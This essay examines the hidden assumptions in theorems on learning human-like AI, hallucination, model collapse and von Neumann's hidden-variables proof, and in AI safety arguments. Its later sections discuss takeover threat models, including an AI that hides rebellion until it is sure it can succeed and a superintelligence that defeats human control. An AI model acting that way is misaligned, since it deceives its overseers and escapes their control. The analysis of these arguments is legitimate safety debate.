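What a machine can learn depends on its data, and its error rate depends on what counts as an error. An impossibility theorem can therefore be correct for one kind of data or one definition of error and still not apply to the ones people care about. Critics have made this objection to three well-known claims: that nobody can feasibly train a human-like AI, that language models must make things up, and that AI trained on the output of other AI must get worse.

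### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level AI by machine learning. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, so such an AI is possible in principle. Their claim is that training one would take an astronomical amount of time and data, and that anything built in the next few decades will therefore be a "decoy".

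The argument is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has error-free records of human behavior, can collect more at will, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each record pairs a situation $s$, written as a string of $n$ bits, with a behavior $b$ that a person showed in it. The records come from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviors, and $B_s$ is the subset that a human might show in situation $s$.

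Ingenia's task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm $A$ such that

$$P(A(s) \in B_s) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

The first term is the probability that $A$ behaves as a human might in a situation drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$. The fraction is the probability that a random guess succeeds. If a human might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. $A$ has to beat that by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, and Ingenia only has to find such an $A$ with probability $\delta(n)$. Both quantities can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. The theorem looks very strong because these requirements are so weak.

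The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of samples $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a string of $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to determine which, and Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.

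Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance by treating $x$ as the situation and $y$ as the behavior. They would run the method several times and test each resulting program on fresh samples. If the best program clearly beat a coin flip, a perfect program would have to exist, and otherwise none would. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

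Like most hardness results, this one is conditional. It assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast randomized algorithms. It does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it still held after October 2026. But the assumption rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. Showing that a problem of any particular size takes an "astronomical" amount of computation would require a further argument.

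### Two meanings of one symbol

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identifies the gap in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Van Rooij and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ for human behavior when they introduce the problem, but for any distribution when they prove the theorem. The proof gives Ingenia's method the data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behavior very well might fail on that data. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

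The proof works if $\mathcal{D}$ can be anything, and the appendix to the original paper requires the method to succeed "regardless of the distribution". But in that case AI-by-Learning is the problem of learning any function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are not learnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that the proof establishes only that, under standard assumptions, there are functions that systems like language models cannot learn, even though a computer can efficiently produce examples of them. The proof does not show whether human behavior is one of those functions.

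There are reasons to think that human behavior is easier to learn than an arbitrary function. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have edges, surfaces and objects that random pixels lack. A proof that human behavior is hard to learn despite this structure would need a mathematical description of the structure. This is why Guerzhoy also objects that "human-like" has no precise definition. The formula refers to the set $B_s$ of human-like behaviors but places almost no restriction on what the set contains, so it applies just as well to a table of coin flips as to human beings.

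In biology, for comparison, predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in general, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic*, a LessWrong post, attributes this to evolution, which has produced only a small and very regular subset of the possible proteins. AlphaFold learned that subset and did not make the general problem any easier. A theorem that the problem is hard across all possible proteins therefore does not show that it is hard for the proteins found in living cells.

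### Would the same proof rule out image classifiers?

A reader can find such a gap without reading the proof closely, by checking whether the argument would also establish something known to be false. If it would, something is wrong with it, and philosophers say that it proves too much. Alexander (2013) popularized this test in *Proving Too Much*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. A commenter on the post explains why the test is valid. If an argument uses premise A to reach conclusion B, and A also leads to a false conclusion C, then A is false and the argument fails, though B may still be true for some other reason.

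Guerzhoy applies the test by replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs. The situation is now a photograph and the behavior is its label, and every step of the proof still holds. It would follow that no one can feasibly train a program to label these photographs even slightly better than chance. But Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained one in 2012 that did far better than chance.

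van Rooij and colleagues had foreseen a different objection, that existing AI systems already seem human-like. They replied that the likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This may be a fair answer to someone impressed by a chatbot. It is no answer to the ImageNet example, where the test consists of counting correct labels.

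A better defense is that ImageNet is a narrow task and human thought is not. The closest thing to this in print is a footnote by van Rooij and Guest in the preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which does not mention Guerzhoy's objection. They write that AI systems cannot predict human performance "in a domain-general sense", but may do so on "well-circumscribed tasks". The distinction is reasonable, but the proof does not use it. The proof never mentions how many domains a behavior covers, and the behaviors in Perfect-vs-Chance are single bits. To use the distinction, van Rooij and Guest would have to show that general human behavior includes problems as hard as those in Perfect-vs-Chance.

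### Can the theorem be repaired?

Van Rooij and colleagues hold that a person with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can. One could argue from this that records of human behavior might include the outputs of arbitrary programs, some of which are impossible to learn.

Guerzhoy doubts that this would work. Human working memory is small, so people write down their intermediate steps, and a learner that sees those steps has an easier task. Removing the steps from the data could make the problem impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, no human or AI can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key used only once), so an AI that failed at this would be no less human-like. A repaired theorem would need examples of human behavior that are both unlearnable and worth learning.

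It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favor some patterns over others. No method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a method with the right bias can do much better on a particular kind of problem. Convolutional networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, which is believed to be why they learn easily from photographs. There may be no bias that suits human behavior as well, but nobody has proved that. Guerzhoy does not claim that machine learning will produce AGI, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has shown AGI to be inevitable.

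Guerzhoy's later paper contains a more speculative argument, based on the fact that people exist. If physical processes produced creatures that use language, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than the ImageNet example because evolution succeeded once, at one level of complexity, whereas intractability is about how fast the required computation grows as problems get larger. Evolution also didn't have to learn from a sample of human behavior. The argument still challenges the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce a human-level mind.

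The theorem appeared in September 2024 in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*. Guerzhoy posted his objection that November, and the same journal published it in 2026. Van Rooij and Guest also published their article in a journal that year, as *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, with some of its claims softened. The preprint's claim that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition in any reliable way became a claim that they "cannot realistically" do so in any reliable "domain-general" way. But when the article came out, van Rooij said in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI* that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition and "won't even be able to get close". The theorem would not support that claim even if human behavior were as hard to learn as the theorem assumes, because an intractable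 problem can still be solvable at the sizes that matter.

### Must language models hallucinate?

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. People often cite two theorems from 2024 together as proof that hallucination is unavoidable, but the theorems use different definitions and have different weaknesses.

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, represent the truth as a function $f$ that gives the one correct answer to every possible prompt. A model hallucinates if its answer differs from $f$ on at least one prompt. They then use a diagonal argument, the method behind Turing's proof about halting. List all the models of a certain kind, such as all those that run in polynomial time, as $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$, and list all prompts as $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$. Now define the truth so that

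$$f(s_i) \ne h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The first model is wrong on the first prompt, the second model on the second prompt, and so on, so every model on the list hallucinates. A refinement makes each model wrong on infinitely many prompts.

The proof is correct, but it starts with the models and then defines a truth that contradicts them. Real facts do not depend on which model a company has released. If people read the argument as a practical limit on AI, they would have to accept the same limit on pocket calculators. For any calculator, someone can define a function whose value is always one more than the calculator's answer. The calculator will be wrong about that function every time, even though it still adds correctly. If the truth is fixed first and is computable, the program that computes it gets every answer right.

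The definition of error also matters. Since only $f(s)$ counts as correct, a model that replies "I don't know" has hallucinated unless that happens to be the right answer, though most people would call the reply honest. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues (2025) changed a different part of the definition, considering how probable an error is instead of whether one exists among infinitely many prompts. They proved that enough good training data can make this probability as small as desired. Both theorems are true and don't conflict, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts that people almost never type.

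### Calibration and facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2024) has a result much closer to practice. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that when the model gives a group of statements a similar probability, that probability matches how often they really occur.

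Suppose that 20% of the facts in the training data appear there exactly once. By a statistical rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the Second World War, the chance that the next fact will be one not in the data is then also about 20%. A calibrated model must therefore spend about 20% of its output on facts it has never seen. But it cannot tell which unseen facts are true, and there are far more plausible false lunches than real ones. Nearly all of that 20% will be false. Leaving out some small terms, the result is

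$$\text{hallucination rate} \gtrsim \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

The bound applies even if the training data contain no errors. But Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that tend to appear many times in the data, such as those about well-known books, or about systematic facts, such as arithmetic. They also suggest that training after the initial stage could reduce the errors the theorem predicts.

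The formula gives a lower minimum hallucination rate for a less calibrated model, so calibration is the assumption to change. Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns (2025) tested this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained small models on data in which they controlled how many facts appeared only once, and the models hallucinated more when there were more such facts. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy.

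Another assumption is that the model is trained only on valid examples. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied a model that must learn an unknown language, meaning a set of valid strings, from samples of it. They proved that for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models cannot both avoid invalid strings and eventually cover all the valid ones. Doing both becomes possible if the training also includes examples marked as invalid. This is encouraging because companies do train their models on feedback about bad answers.

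### Models that can abstain

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extend the earlier result to models that answer questions. They explain it through a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that never generated errors could be used to do this perfectly, so a model will generate errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. They show that its error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate. They also argue that base models, which are trained only to predict text, should be roughly calibrated because of how they are trained.

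But they reject the conclusion that all language models must hallucinate, and give a simple counterexample. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer whatever these cover, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, because the program would not be calibrated in the theorem's sense. The program would be of limited use, so the practical question is how much a model can answer before its errors become unacceptable.

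Kalai and his coauthors think that models guess more than they need to because most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a model should always guess. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and taking away three points for a wrong answer. In general, with a confidence threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

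$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. Honest uncertainty becomes the best strategy.

Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show how much abstaining can matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model was two points less accurate but made about a third as many errors. It still made a lot of errors, but no theorem proves that a model has to make them.

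### Model collapse

As AI-written text spreads online, some of it ends up in the training data of later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, warned that this could ruin those models. Each model makes small errors, and the next one learns those errors and adds its own. Rare events tend to disappear first because a finite sample can easily miss them. In one example, the prompt was a passage about medieval church architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

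In the main version of their analysis, each model trains only on the output of the one before it. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the new data are added to the old data rather than replacing them. The calculation for linear regression is short and shows how much the result depends on whether the old data are kept.

Suppose that the true relationship is $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where $w^*$ is a list of $d$ unknown coefficients and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. The first model estimates $w^*$ from $T$ real examples. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, its average squared error is

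$$E = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1}.$$

The model then labels the same $T$ inputs, with fresh noise, to produce training data for the next model. If those data replace the old ones, the second model's estimate is the first model's plus a new random error of the same size. The errors are independent, so their expected squares add, and after $n$ models the total expected squared error is $nE$.

If the data accumulate, the $n$th model trains on $n$ batches of equal size. The first $n-1$ batches on their own would give the previous model's estimate. The new batch would give that estimate plus a new error, but it makes up only $1/n$ of the data, so the estimate moves by only $1/n$ of the new error. The squared error therefore rises by $E/n^2$, and the total is

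$$E\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E \approx 1.645E.$$

| Models trained, counting the first | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $E$ | $E$ |
| 2 | $2E$ | $1.25E$ |
| 5 | $5E$ | $1.46E$ |
| 10 | $10E$ | $1.55E$ |
| 100 | $100E$ | $1.63E$ |

For instance, with 10 coefficients, 111 examples and noise of variance 1, the first model's error, $E$, is 0.1. The tenth model's error is 1.0 if new synthetic data replaces the old data at each step, and about 0.155 if the data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with small language models trained on children's stories and with molecule and image generators.

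The steady growth in the middle column depends both on replacement and on every generation using the same number of examples. If each model trained on twice as many examples as the last, it would add about half as much new error as the one before, and the total would stay below about $2E$ even if all the old data were thrown away.

### Which assumption is realistic?

Full replacement of the original data is unrealistic because older data remains on the internet when companies train new models. Shumailov and colleagues had also tested a version in which each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, and found only minor degradation. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the research, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions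 that do not match how companies train models.

But accumulation is also an idealization. The tenth model in the regression example trains on ten times as much data as the first, which makes it more expensive to train. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when real and synthetic data accumulate but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Performance worsened gradually, without the explosive decline seen under replacement. This setup is probably closer to practice than either extreme, since developers cannot train on everything.

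Keeping the old data is not always enough. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that, for a type of regression, even a small, fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This differs from the collapse in the table because the model fails to get better but doesn't keep getting worse. Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir showed in *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) that accumulation works for a broad class of statistical models under standard technical conditions. They also constructed models that violate those conditions and collapse very quickly, even with all the original data still in the training set.

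All of these analyses also assume that nobody checks the synthetic data. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) that selecting the better outputs before training can prevent the decline, even if the selection is imperfect. Developers already filter their data, and they can often check answers automatically in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Shumailov's warning matters most for a developer who has little human-made data, cannot tell it apart from AI output and has no good way to judge quality.

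### Testing an assumption

A reader can find the assumption that a theorem depends on by following each symbol from where the authors explain it to where they use it. Guerzhoy found the gap in the Ingenia theorem by doing this with $\mathcal{D}$. The order of choices also matters. In the diagonal argument about hallucination, the truth is chosen after the models.

The next step is to change the assumption and redo the proof. If the conclusion still holds, the theorem is stronger than it looked. For example, checking neural networks remained hard even after researchers added random noise to the weights. If the conclusion changes, the dispute is about which assumption is closer to reality. Settling it takes evidence, such as whether companies throw away their old data, rather than more mathematics.

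Often the quickest check is to apply the proof to something known to work. If the proof rules it out, the reader knows the proof has a mistake without having to find it. But the example has to satisfy the theorem's premises. An author can fairly reply that it doesn't, but then has to say which premise it violates, and this often reveals the hidden assumption. The author can also accept the strange conclusion. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay on gwern.net, describes how the same valid argument can lead one person to believe its conclusion and another to reject one of its premises. The best examples are therefore those nobody can seriously deny, like a program that labels photographs correctly.

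## Circular arguments, in physics and in AI

An argument is circular if it has a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. Philosophers also call this begging the question, or *petitio principii*. An example is "Everything Anna says is true. Anna says that she is honest. Therefore Anna is honest." The argument is valid, and its premises may be true, but it cannot persuade anyone who doubts Anna's honesty, because that person will reject the first premise.

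Circularity is hard to see because the premises of every valid argument, good or bad, already guarantee its conclusion. It matters whether someone who doubts the conclusion could still accept each premise. Someone in 1836 who hoped to trisect every angle could have accepted all of Wantzel's premises, since they only describe what a straightedge and compass can do, and would then have had to give up the hope. The reasons given for a premise also matter. The argument about Anna is no longer circular if other people have checked a long record of her statements.

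Most circular premises are less obvious than Anna's because they look like definitions or technical conditions. The best-documented case is in a famous book on quantum mechanics, and historians still disagree about whether its argument was circular.

### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of a measurement's possible results. Physicists wondered whether these probabilities were like the statistics of a gas, which they use because nobody can track every molecule. If so, particles would have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out hidden variables.

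Von Neumann reasoned about large collections of particles. $\text{Exp}(R)$ denotes the average result of measuring a quantity $R$ across a collection. If hidden variables exist, one could in principle sort the particles into groups whose hidden variables have the same values. Every measurement of $R$ within a group would then give the same result, equal to the group's $\text{Exp}(R)$. Physicists call such a group dispersion-free.

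One of his premises was that averages add up:

$$\text{Exp}(R+S) = \text{Exp}(R) + \text{Exp}(S).$$

This rule is obvious when someone can measure $R$ and $S$ together and add the results. Von Neumann also applied it to quantities that nobody can measure together, such as a function of a particle's position and a function of its momentum. The rule is true of every collection that quantum mechanics describes, but he also required it of the hypothetical sorted groups. His other main premises match each physical quantity with a mathematical object called an operator. Together, the premises imply that no group can be dispersion-free.

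The spin of an electron shows how the contradiction arises (figures from Bub 2010, *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*). In suitable units, measuring spin along one axis, $x$, always gives +1 or −1. So does measuring it along $y$, at right angles to $x$, but nobody can measure both at once. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity that is the sum of the two. Measuring it takes a third experiment, with the measuring magnet turned halfway between $x$ and $y$, and the result is always $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$, about ±1.41.

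Suppose that hidden variables fix the results for $x$, $y$ and their sum. The values for $x$ and $y$ can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, but measuring the sum gives $\pm\sqrt{2}$. In a dispersion-free group, each average is the value itself, so von Neumann's rule requires the two figures to be equal. Because they never are, the rule excludes hidden variables.

The same example gives a reason to doubt the rule. If electrons are prepared so that $x$ always gives +1, measurements of $y$ give +1 and −1 equally often, so the averages are 1 and 0. Quantum mechanics predicts that the sum will be $+\sqrt{2}$ in 85.4% of measurements and $-\sqrt{2}$ in the other 14.6%, which averages to 1. The averages add up even though the values could not add up for any single electron.

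### Hermann's objection and Bell's counterexample

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher who had been the mathematician Emmy Noether's first doctoral student, published an objection in 1935. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reproduce the central passages in translation. Hermann wrote that the proof stands or falls with the rule about averages. The rule is safe for a collection whose members all have the same wave function, $\phi$, which is the description quantum mechanics gives of a particle. The average of $R$ is then $(R\phi,\phi)$, and by ordinary algebra

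$$((R+S)\phi,\phi) = (R\phi,\phi) + (S\phi,\phi).$$

But this does not cover smaller groups selected by a newly discovered feature. Extending the rule to them means assuming that no feature beyond the wave function affects the results. Von Neumann had set out to prove that assumption, so Hermann concluded that "the proof runs in a circle".

Physicists went on citing the proof. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics, but many of them still did not change their minds. John Bell later made the same objection as Hermann without knowing of her work. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, addressed it to readers who believed that von Neumann had settled the question. He pointed out that hidden groups have to reproduce the peculiarities of quantum mechanics only when averaged together, so there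 is no reason to demand those peculiarities of each group separately.

Bell also built a counterexample. Give each electron a hidden number $\lambda$ between −0.5 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. For the electrons described above, his model gives these results:

| Hidden number | Share of electrons | $x$ | $y$ | Measured sum | $x$ plus $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | +1 | +1 | $+\sqrt{2}$ | 2 |
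| −0.354 to 0 | 35.4% | +1 | −1 | $+\sqrt{2}$ | 0 |
| −0.5 to −0.354 | 14.6% | +1 | −1 | $-\sqrt{2}$ | 0 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every electron has a definite result for every measurement, and the averages match those of quantum mechanics exactly. The last two columns differ in every row except the average. Bell did not claim that $\lambda$ had any physical meaning. A toy model was enough because he only wanted to show that von Neumann's proof did not rule out such a scheme.

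Bell then tried to repair the theorem by applying its rule about averages only to quantities that can be measured together. A result by the mathematician Andrew Gleason shows that even this narrower rule excludes dispersion-free groups for all but the simplest systems. But Bell found that this version also relies on an unstated assumption, that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else is measured at the same time. A hidden-variable theory can reject that assumption, so the repaired theorem limits what such a theory can be like but does not rule one out.

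### A circle or only a bad premise?

Hermann was later willing to drop her charge that von Neumann had argued in a circle. In *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, Reichenberger (2024) reports that the historian Max Jammer wrote to her in 1968 that making an unnecessarily restrictive assumption is different from arguing in a circle. Jammer said von Neumann had used ordinary quantum states to motivate his rule, not to derive it. Hermann replied that he might be right. Her main point had been that von Neumann drew his conclusion too hastily.

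The case is close. Bell admitted that at first sight the rule "seems very reasonable", so a believer in hidden variables might have granted it in 1932 and then found that it ruled them out, which is how a good argument works. But a believer who has done the arithmetic for spin will no longer grant the rule without a further reason. The only reason available was that the rule holds for ordinary quantum states, and it carries over to the hidden groups only if they are no different, which is the point in dispute. The proof therefore rests on either an unsupported axiom or a circular defense of it, and in both cases it fails to exclude hidden variables.

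### What von Neumann claimed

Bub holds that Bell misread the proof, and Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees and argues that Hermann misread it too. Von Neumann himself stressed that if nobody can measure $R$ and $S$ together, it is unclear what $R+S$ means. On their reading, he used the rule about averages to define $R+S$ as the quantity whose average equals the sum of the averages of $R$ and $S$. Because the rule is a definition, it cannot be a false premise, and his real assumption was that the quantity it defines corresponds to the sum of the two operators.

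On this reading the theorem is correct and informative. It shows that any hidden-variable theory must break the link between physical quantities and operators, as Bohm's theory does. In that theory a particle in a closed box can be at rest, although a measurement of its momentum will find it moving left or right. The measurement disturbs the particle and does not reveal a momentum it already had.

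Dieks also quotes careful passages from von Neumann, who wrote that hidden variables would require essential changes to the theory and that it would be an exaggeration to say causality was finished. But von Neumann also wrote that there was "no reason and no excuse" to keep talking about causality in nature.

Mermin and Schack answer that $R+S$ can also be defined from von Neumann's premises, as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of the operators. The rule about averages is then a substantive claim, and it can fail for the hidden groups without contradicting quantum mechanics. They are astonished that von Neumann never considered giving it up. He blamed the premises about operators instead, and concluded that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" if hidden variables existed.

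The dispute is over which of two statements is the definition and which is the assumption. Nobody in it doubts the mathematics or thinks that hidden variables are impossible. Which is which makes no difference to a defender of hidden variables, who can reject either statement for the hidden groups and keep every prediction of quantum mechanics. Bub and Dieks have good evidence that von Neumann left room for a different kind of theory. But Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics, so "objectively false" was a misleading description of what it would require, and readers who took the proof as a prohibition had some excuse.

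### How much did his standing matter?

In the popular story, Hermann refuted von Neumann's proof and physicists ignored her because he was so eminent. *Grete Hermann* (2008) gives roughly this account, saying that she identified a decisive error in the proof but people kept citing it. Reichenberger questions the story and notes that scholars never entirely forgot Hermann's work, although English-speaking historians and philosophers paid it little attention.

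Hermann's letters, which Dieks examined, also complicate it. In 1933 she sent an early version of her criticism to several leading physicists. Paul Dirac seems not to have replied, but Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker took it seriously and discussed a joint answer. Weizsäcker wrote to her that December and conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic theory, though he thought there were strong physical reasons against one. Hermann argued about those reasons with Heisenberg for months, and by June 1934 he had convinced her. In her 1935 essay, she rejects von Neumann's proof but accepts, on other grounds, that hidden variables will not restore determinism.

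These physicists therefore did not need the proof, and had little reason to campaign against it. They made their concession in a private letter, which students who learned about the proof from textbooks could not find. Hermann published in a German philosophical journal, and Dieks thinks her style was unlikely to catch physicists' attention. She belonged to a socialist group that the Nazis had banned, and she had moved to Britain by early 1938. She also lacked a working counterexample, which Bohm and Bell later had.

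Von Neumann's reputation probably helped the proof survive Bohm's counterexample. But Bell found Bohm's explanation of where the proof went wrong unclear, so physicists had a theory that contradicted the proof and no good explanation of the mistake. Researchers can separate the effect of reputation from other causes like this one with experiments that change only the author's name, but not from a single historical episode.

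### Safety plans that start from a known goal

Both optimists and pessimists about AI are accused of assuming what they need to prove. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this accusation against a common optimistic argument. It holds that people do not have to predict what a powerful AI will do if they know its utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome and so describes what the AI is trying to achieve. For example, people cannot predict the next move of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but they know it will try to win. By the same reasoning, an AI known to value human welfare would be safe whatever specific actions it took.

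Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this depends on what a utility function is. It might be a summary of behavior, as when people say that rabbits want carrots because rabbits tend to eat them. In that case, we can know that an AI does not want to hurt people only if we already know that it will not tend to hurt them. It might instead be something the AI learns in training. A robot trained to find the red square in a maze may have learned to seek red ground, and may start painting the floor if someone gives it red paint. Or engineers might write the function directly into the system. The two critics grant that writing it in directly would solve the problem, but call this a technological fantasy for the kinds of AI companies are building.

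The behavioral version of the plan is circular only if its supporters offer no evidence besides the definition. Past behavior is evidence about future behavior, and AlphaGo's record is a good reason to expect it to try to win its next game. But nobody has a record of how an AI acts when it could seize power. The version about learned goals is not circular, but its premise is unsupported. Developers might support that premise by studying the network's internal workings, if they could do so well enough to tell a liking for red ground from a skill at mazes.

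Some plans avoid circular reasoning by stating their premise openly. "Guaranteed Safe AI", a proposal that Großmann discusses, combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a program that checks the AI against both. Its guarantee holds only if the model and the specification are right. Großmann rightly considers an accurate model of an open, changing world a strong assumption. But a doubter can see the condition and test it, so the argument is not circular.

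### Definitions of superintelligence

Pessimists can build their conclusion into a definition. If someone defines a superintelligence as a system that can defeat every human attempt to control it, then people cannot control a superintelligence, but nothing follows about the machines that companies might build. A doubter can accept the definition and deny that such a system will ever exist. Pessimists can repair the argument by defining superintelligence in terms of measurable abilities, such as skill at research or planning, and then giving a separate reason why a system with those abilities would escape control.

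Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to making this mistake themselves. They suggest that if a less intelligent system can easily predict another system's actions, the other one "arguably is not so intelligent after all". Anyone who thinks that people could predict a very intelligent AI would reject that. They also offer a longer argument, however, which does not depend on the definition:

1. No intelligent system can know the result of its own deliberation for certain before it has deliberated.
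2. If a procedure could predict whether a highly intelligent AI will act safely, the AI could run that procedure on itself and know the result in advance.
3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

The first premise rests only on the intuition that the only way to find out which option the reasons favor is to weigh them. The argument for the second premise is that a safety procedure would have to be simpler than the AI, so the AI could easily run it.

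This argument is not circular, because a doubter could share the intuition. It fails because knowing that a decision will have a certain feature is not the same as knowing the decision. A chess program that considers only legal moves has to finish calculating to determine which one it will choose, but the move is certain in advance to be legal. An AI whose every output has to pass a fixed filter, as in the design by Melo and colleagues, is similar.

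Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument does not rule out predictions that are very likely, but not certain, to be right. For example, people can be fairly sure, without thinking it through, that they will not eat ice cream tonight. To argue against such predictions, they cite a 1970 theorem that they take to show that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for a powerful AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and perhaps as dangerous. They present this only as an initial case. It seems doubtful as a general claim about safety, since a fence can keep a cow in a field even though it is much simpler than the cow.

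Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a subtler definition in a passage their critics often quote. They divide the future into a time before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and a time after, when an AI that tried "would succeed". They say engineers can test their methods only during the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nothing guarantees such a sharp division. They compare AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages like this, and that developers can find and fix problems at each one.

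The definition itself is sound, because if AI ever becomes able to defeat humanity, some system will be the first that can, however gradual the progress. But it does not follow that the earlier stages teach developers nothing useful. That conclusion requires a reason to think that systems behave differently once they can win. S.K. gives one in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply on LessWrong, which is that an AI may not rebel until it knows it can succeed. This repairs the argument by replacing the definition with a claim about AI behavior, for which people can look for evidence.

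### Misalignment inferred from bad outcomes

Großmann argues that the word "misalignment" invites circular reasoning. It can mean that an AI departs from a target someone has set, such as a user's instructions, or that the AI causes harm, and people slide from one meaning to the other. When an AI does harm that nobody wanted, they reason that the result was unintended, so the AI must have been misaligned. Intentions are vague enough that someone can nearly always describe them afterward so that the outcome violates them. "Misalignment causes harm" then explains nothing, because every harmful outcome is counted as misalignment.

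Großmann imagines that in 2000 an AI invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the standards of that year, the AI did what people wanted. If Transformers later severely damaged society, anyone judging the AI by consequences would have to say it had been misaligned all along. It is also unclear when to stop judging, because the consequences continue indefinitely.

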